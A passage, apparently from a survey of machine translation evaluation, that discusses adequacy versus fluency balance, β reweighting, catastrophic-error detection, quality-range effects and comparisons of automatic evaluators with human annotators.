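| U | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

An evaluator that detects only adequacy errors ranks P, Q and R correctly but ranks S, T and U in reverse order. An evaluator that detects only fluency errors ranks S, T and U correctly and reverses P, Q and R. The type of penalty that varies more between systems determines the ranking by total score, and therefore which evaluator looks better.

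In WMT's data, adequacy usually affects a system's MQM ranking more than fluency does. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* separated adequacy errors from fluency errors in five MQM data sets from 2023 and 2024. Ranking by adequacy and ranking by fluency gave different orders for 26% to 33% of system pairs. Adequacy penalties alone reproduced 96% of the full MQM ordering on average, compared with 76% for fluency penalties alone. An evaluator that found every fluency error and nothing else would therefore have an average pairwise accuracy of only 0.76.

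Some of this imbalance is deliberate, because experts consider a wrong meaning worse than an awkward phrase. The rest comes from the selection of systems. To separate the two causes, the paper uses the F-statistic, which divides the variation between systems by the variation within them. Doubling all adequacy penalties would quadruple both variations and leave F unchanged. The average F was 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the systems differed more in adequacy even when the heavier penalties are accounted for.

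The paper's correction adds artificial systems, made by regrouping existing translations so that, for example, one system contains mostly fluent translations and another mostly clumsy ones. Adding them lowered the pairwise accuracy of the adequacy ranking from 0.96 to 0.80. The fluency ranking's accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.76 to 0.73. The gap between the two kinds of evaluator narrowed mostly because the adequacy-oriented kind did worse.

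Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object to this method, which Shayegh had helped to develop. Sorting translations by quality makes each artificial system far more consistent than any real one, and this distorts the p-values that SPA relies on. They also argue that nobody knows how much real translation systems differ in adequacy and fluency, so there is no correct balance to restore. Their alternative is to let the researcher choose the balance:

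β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

Both variances are calculated across the systems' mean penalties. In the invented tests, β is 0.99 for P, Q and R, and 0.04 for S, T and U. To reach a chosen β, the method gives each real system a weight. Each pair of systems then counts in proportion to the product of the two systems' weights. Many sets of weights can produce the same β, so an algorithm finds the set closest to equal weights. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and 1/Σwᵢ² is the effective number of systems, a measure of how much of the test is left after reweighting.

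Shayegh and Kazemi applied this to several versions of MetricX and xCOMET. On the 2024 English–German data, the evaluators' ranking hardly depended on β. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, the ranking changed repeatedly, and a small change in emphasis was enough to change which evaluator came first, as the effective number of systems never fell below 14 out of 15.

Reweighting can't create differences that aren't in the data. In the 2024 Japanese–Chinese set, few pairs of systems differ mainly in fluency, so only a narrow range of β is practical. The same β can also produce different preferences in different data sets. Shayegh and Kazemi advise users to write a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, decide which they prefer, and adjust β until the test favors evaluators with the same preference. Even with β fixed, rankings of evaluators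 changed when Shayegh and Kazemi removed systems at random, so the balance between adequacy and fluency isn't the only reason results differ from year to year.

A simpler check is to report agreement with the adequacy and fluency penalties separately. It needs MQM data, because ESA marks have no categories.

### Severe failures

A correlation gives little weight to rare disasters, but one of them can matter more to a user than many small errors. The test of catastrophic translations (ESA scores below 10) by Lavie and colleagues also shows how far evaluators are behind people. These are the F1 values in percent for the three languages in which many translations were in the wrong dialect, language or script:

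| Judge | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| UvA-MT | 76 | 49 | 69 |
| Output-only sentinel | 80 | 54 | 32 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76 | 25 | 29 |
| Lowest of all evaluators | 76 | 18 | 7 |

If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, calling all of them catastrophic gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

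F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

For Arabic, 19 evaluators score exactly 76%, which is almost certainly this baseline and corresponds to a p of about 0.61. The second human gained 22 of the 24 points between the baseline and a perfect score, while GPT-4.1 gained 8 and Claude 4 only 1. The human lead on Arabic is therefore much larger than it appears from the raw percentages.

These results barely resemble the system-level ranking. GEMBA-v2 had an SPA of 0.811, yet it either missed most of the catastrophic Serbian translations or flagged them among many false alarms. COMETKiwi-22 had an SPA of only 0.526 but was among the better detectors. UvA-MT, which ranked systems worse than chance, came close to GPT-4.1 on Serbian. Someone who needs to detect broken output could easily choose the wrong evaluator from the main results.

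The comparison with the human may be a little unfair, because annotators knew which dialect and script the task required, while COMETKiwi-22 receives only the source and the translation. The same person may also have produced both human annotations. But a user would have the same problem with an evaluator that isn't given the target language, so the failure is real even if it would be easy to fix.

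Many test sets contain too few disasters for this analysis, in which case researchers can use challenge sets. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, argue for them because averages over large test sets don't show where an evaluator is strong or weak. The WMT25 challenge sets showed that evaluators could still give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source.

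### The quality range that matters

An evaluator that easily separates good systems from bad ones may be useless for choosing between two good ones. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on the 2023 English–German data by narrowing the comparison in two steps. They first compared only translations of the same source, then only those without a major error. These are Spearman correlations with the MQM scores, on samples of equal size:

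| Evaluator | All translations together | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| chrF | 0.227 | 0.267 | 0.136 |

COMET and GEMBA-MQM were equally good at comparing translations of the same source, but GEMBA-MQM was much better when all the translations were good. The last column matters most to a developer of a strong system.

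Part of the drop in that column comes from the data rather than the evaluators, because the same amount of annotation noise lowers a correlation more when all penalties lie between 0 and 5 and many are tied. The order of the evaluators is therefore more informative than the correlation values themselves.

*Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* describes how to run this kind of check without human scores. The method takes real outputs from the relevant context, such as one system or one quality range, and damages each in four randomly chosen ways. A program might drop a word, swap two words, or prompt a language model to introduce an error. Local accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator scores the original above its damaged copy.

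For translation, local accuracy varied significantly with the system that had produced the outputs, and the ranking of the evaluators changed too. Accuracy was low for poor translations and rose almost steadily with their quality. Agrawal and colleagues found instead that evaluators struggle with good translations, but on a different task. Deciding which of two nearly perfect sentences is better is hard even for people, whereas noticing a missing word in an otherwise perfect sentence is fairly easy.

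Local accuracy is therefore a minimum requirement. An evaluator that fails this test in the range where it will be used shouldn't be trusted there, but passing doesn't show that it can compare two strong systems. Some of the low accuracy on poor translations could also occur because it is hard to make a bad translation clearly worse.

### Comparing with a second human annotator

Agreement figures are easier to interpret next to a human result. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, treated one set of MQM annotations as the gold standard and ranked other human annotations alongside the automatic evaluators. They kept only segments for which completely different people had produced the annotations. The table compares the second set of MQM annotations with one strong evaluator for each data set:

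| Data set | Second human: SPA | Second human: tie-calibrated accuracy | Evaluator | SPA | Tie-calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 0.965 | 0.589 | BLEURT-20 | 0.855 | 0.517 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 0.881 | 0.557 | BLEURT-20 | 0.675 | 0.501 |
| 2022 English–German | 0.945 | 0.556 | MetricX-23, no reference | 0.949 | 0.576 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 0.808 | 0.471 | MetricX-23 | 0.877 | 0.484 |
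| 2023 English–German | 0.932 | 0.577 | GEMBA-MQM | 0.945 | 0.585 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 0.952 | 0.529 | GEMBA-MQM | 0.932 | 0.528 |

Human annotators clearly outperformed automatic evaluators on the 2020 data. On the later data, the evaluators matched or beat them, and annotators who used simpler protocols than MQM often did even worse. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, an ESA annotation had an SPA of 0.801, compared with 0.861 for CometKiwi-XXL.

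Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that machines now judge translations as well as people. Tie-calibrated accuracy disadvantages human scores because they take few distinct values. The 2023 English–German comparison covers only 145 segments. In the English–Spanish data, the output-only sentinel, which never sees the source, tied with the ESA annotation under SPA and beat it under tie-calibrated accuracy. Such a model can't judge translations better than someone who sees the source, so beating a human on this kind of test isn't enough to show better judgment.

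The result has at least three possible explanations, and a simple model helps to separate them. Suppose each annotator's score is the true quality plus random error, with the same amount of error for everyone. If two annotators' scores correlate at ρ, a perfect evaluator would correlate with either of them at √ρ, which is 0.5 when ρ = 0.25. An evaluator can therefore correlate with an annotator much more strongly than two annotators correlate with each other, without anything being wrong.

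If the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the annotators', this model implies that an evaluator that outperforms the second annotator has better judgment, because it can do so only if its scores contain less error than one person's. This is quite plausible for current evaluators, since they apply the same standard to every segment and don't get tired.

**Noisy labels** make beating a single annotator less impressive. If the annotators were careless or the guidelines were unclear, ρ is low, and even a mediocre evaluator can do it. That evaluator might still lose to a careful expert or to the average of several people.

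Shared bias violates the model's assumption. An evaluator trained on MQM scores can learn what MQM annotators tend to penalize, including things that don't affect quality. It then agrees with the gold scores more closely than an ESA annotator who doesn't share those habits does. Proietti and colleagues point to an evaluator that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers optimized it to match the individual raters.

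They also repeated their comparison with other human annotations as the gold standard, and the overall findings held. This is evidence against the evaluators matching only particular annotators, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the annotators share.

Averaging more annotators' scores into the gold score would help distinguish the explanations. If the evaluator is a better judge, its agreement with the gold score should rise as the noise in that score shrinks. If it imitates one group of raters, its agreement should fall when raters with different training or habits are added. To detect a bias common to all annotators, researchers could ask experts to choose between the two judgments on the segments where the evaluator and the gold score disagree most, without telling them which judgment came from a person.
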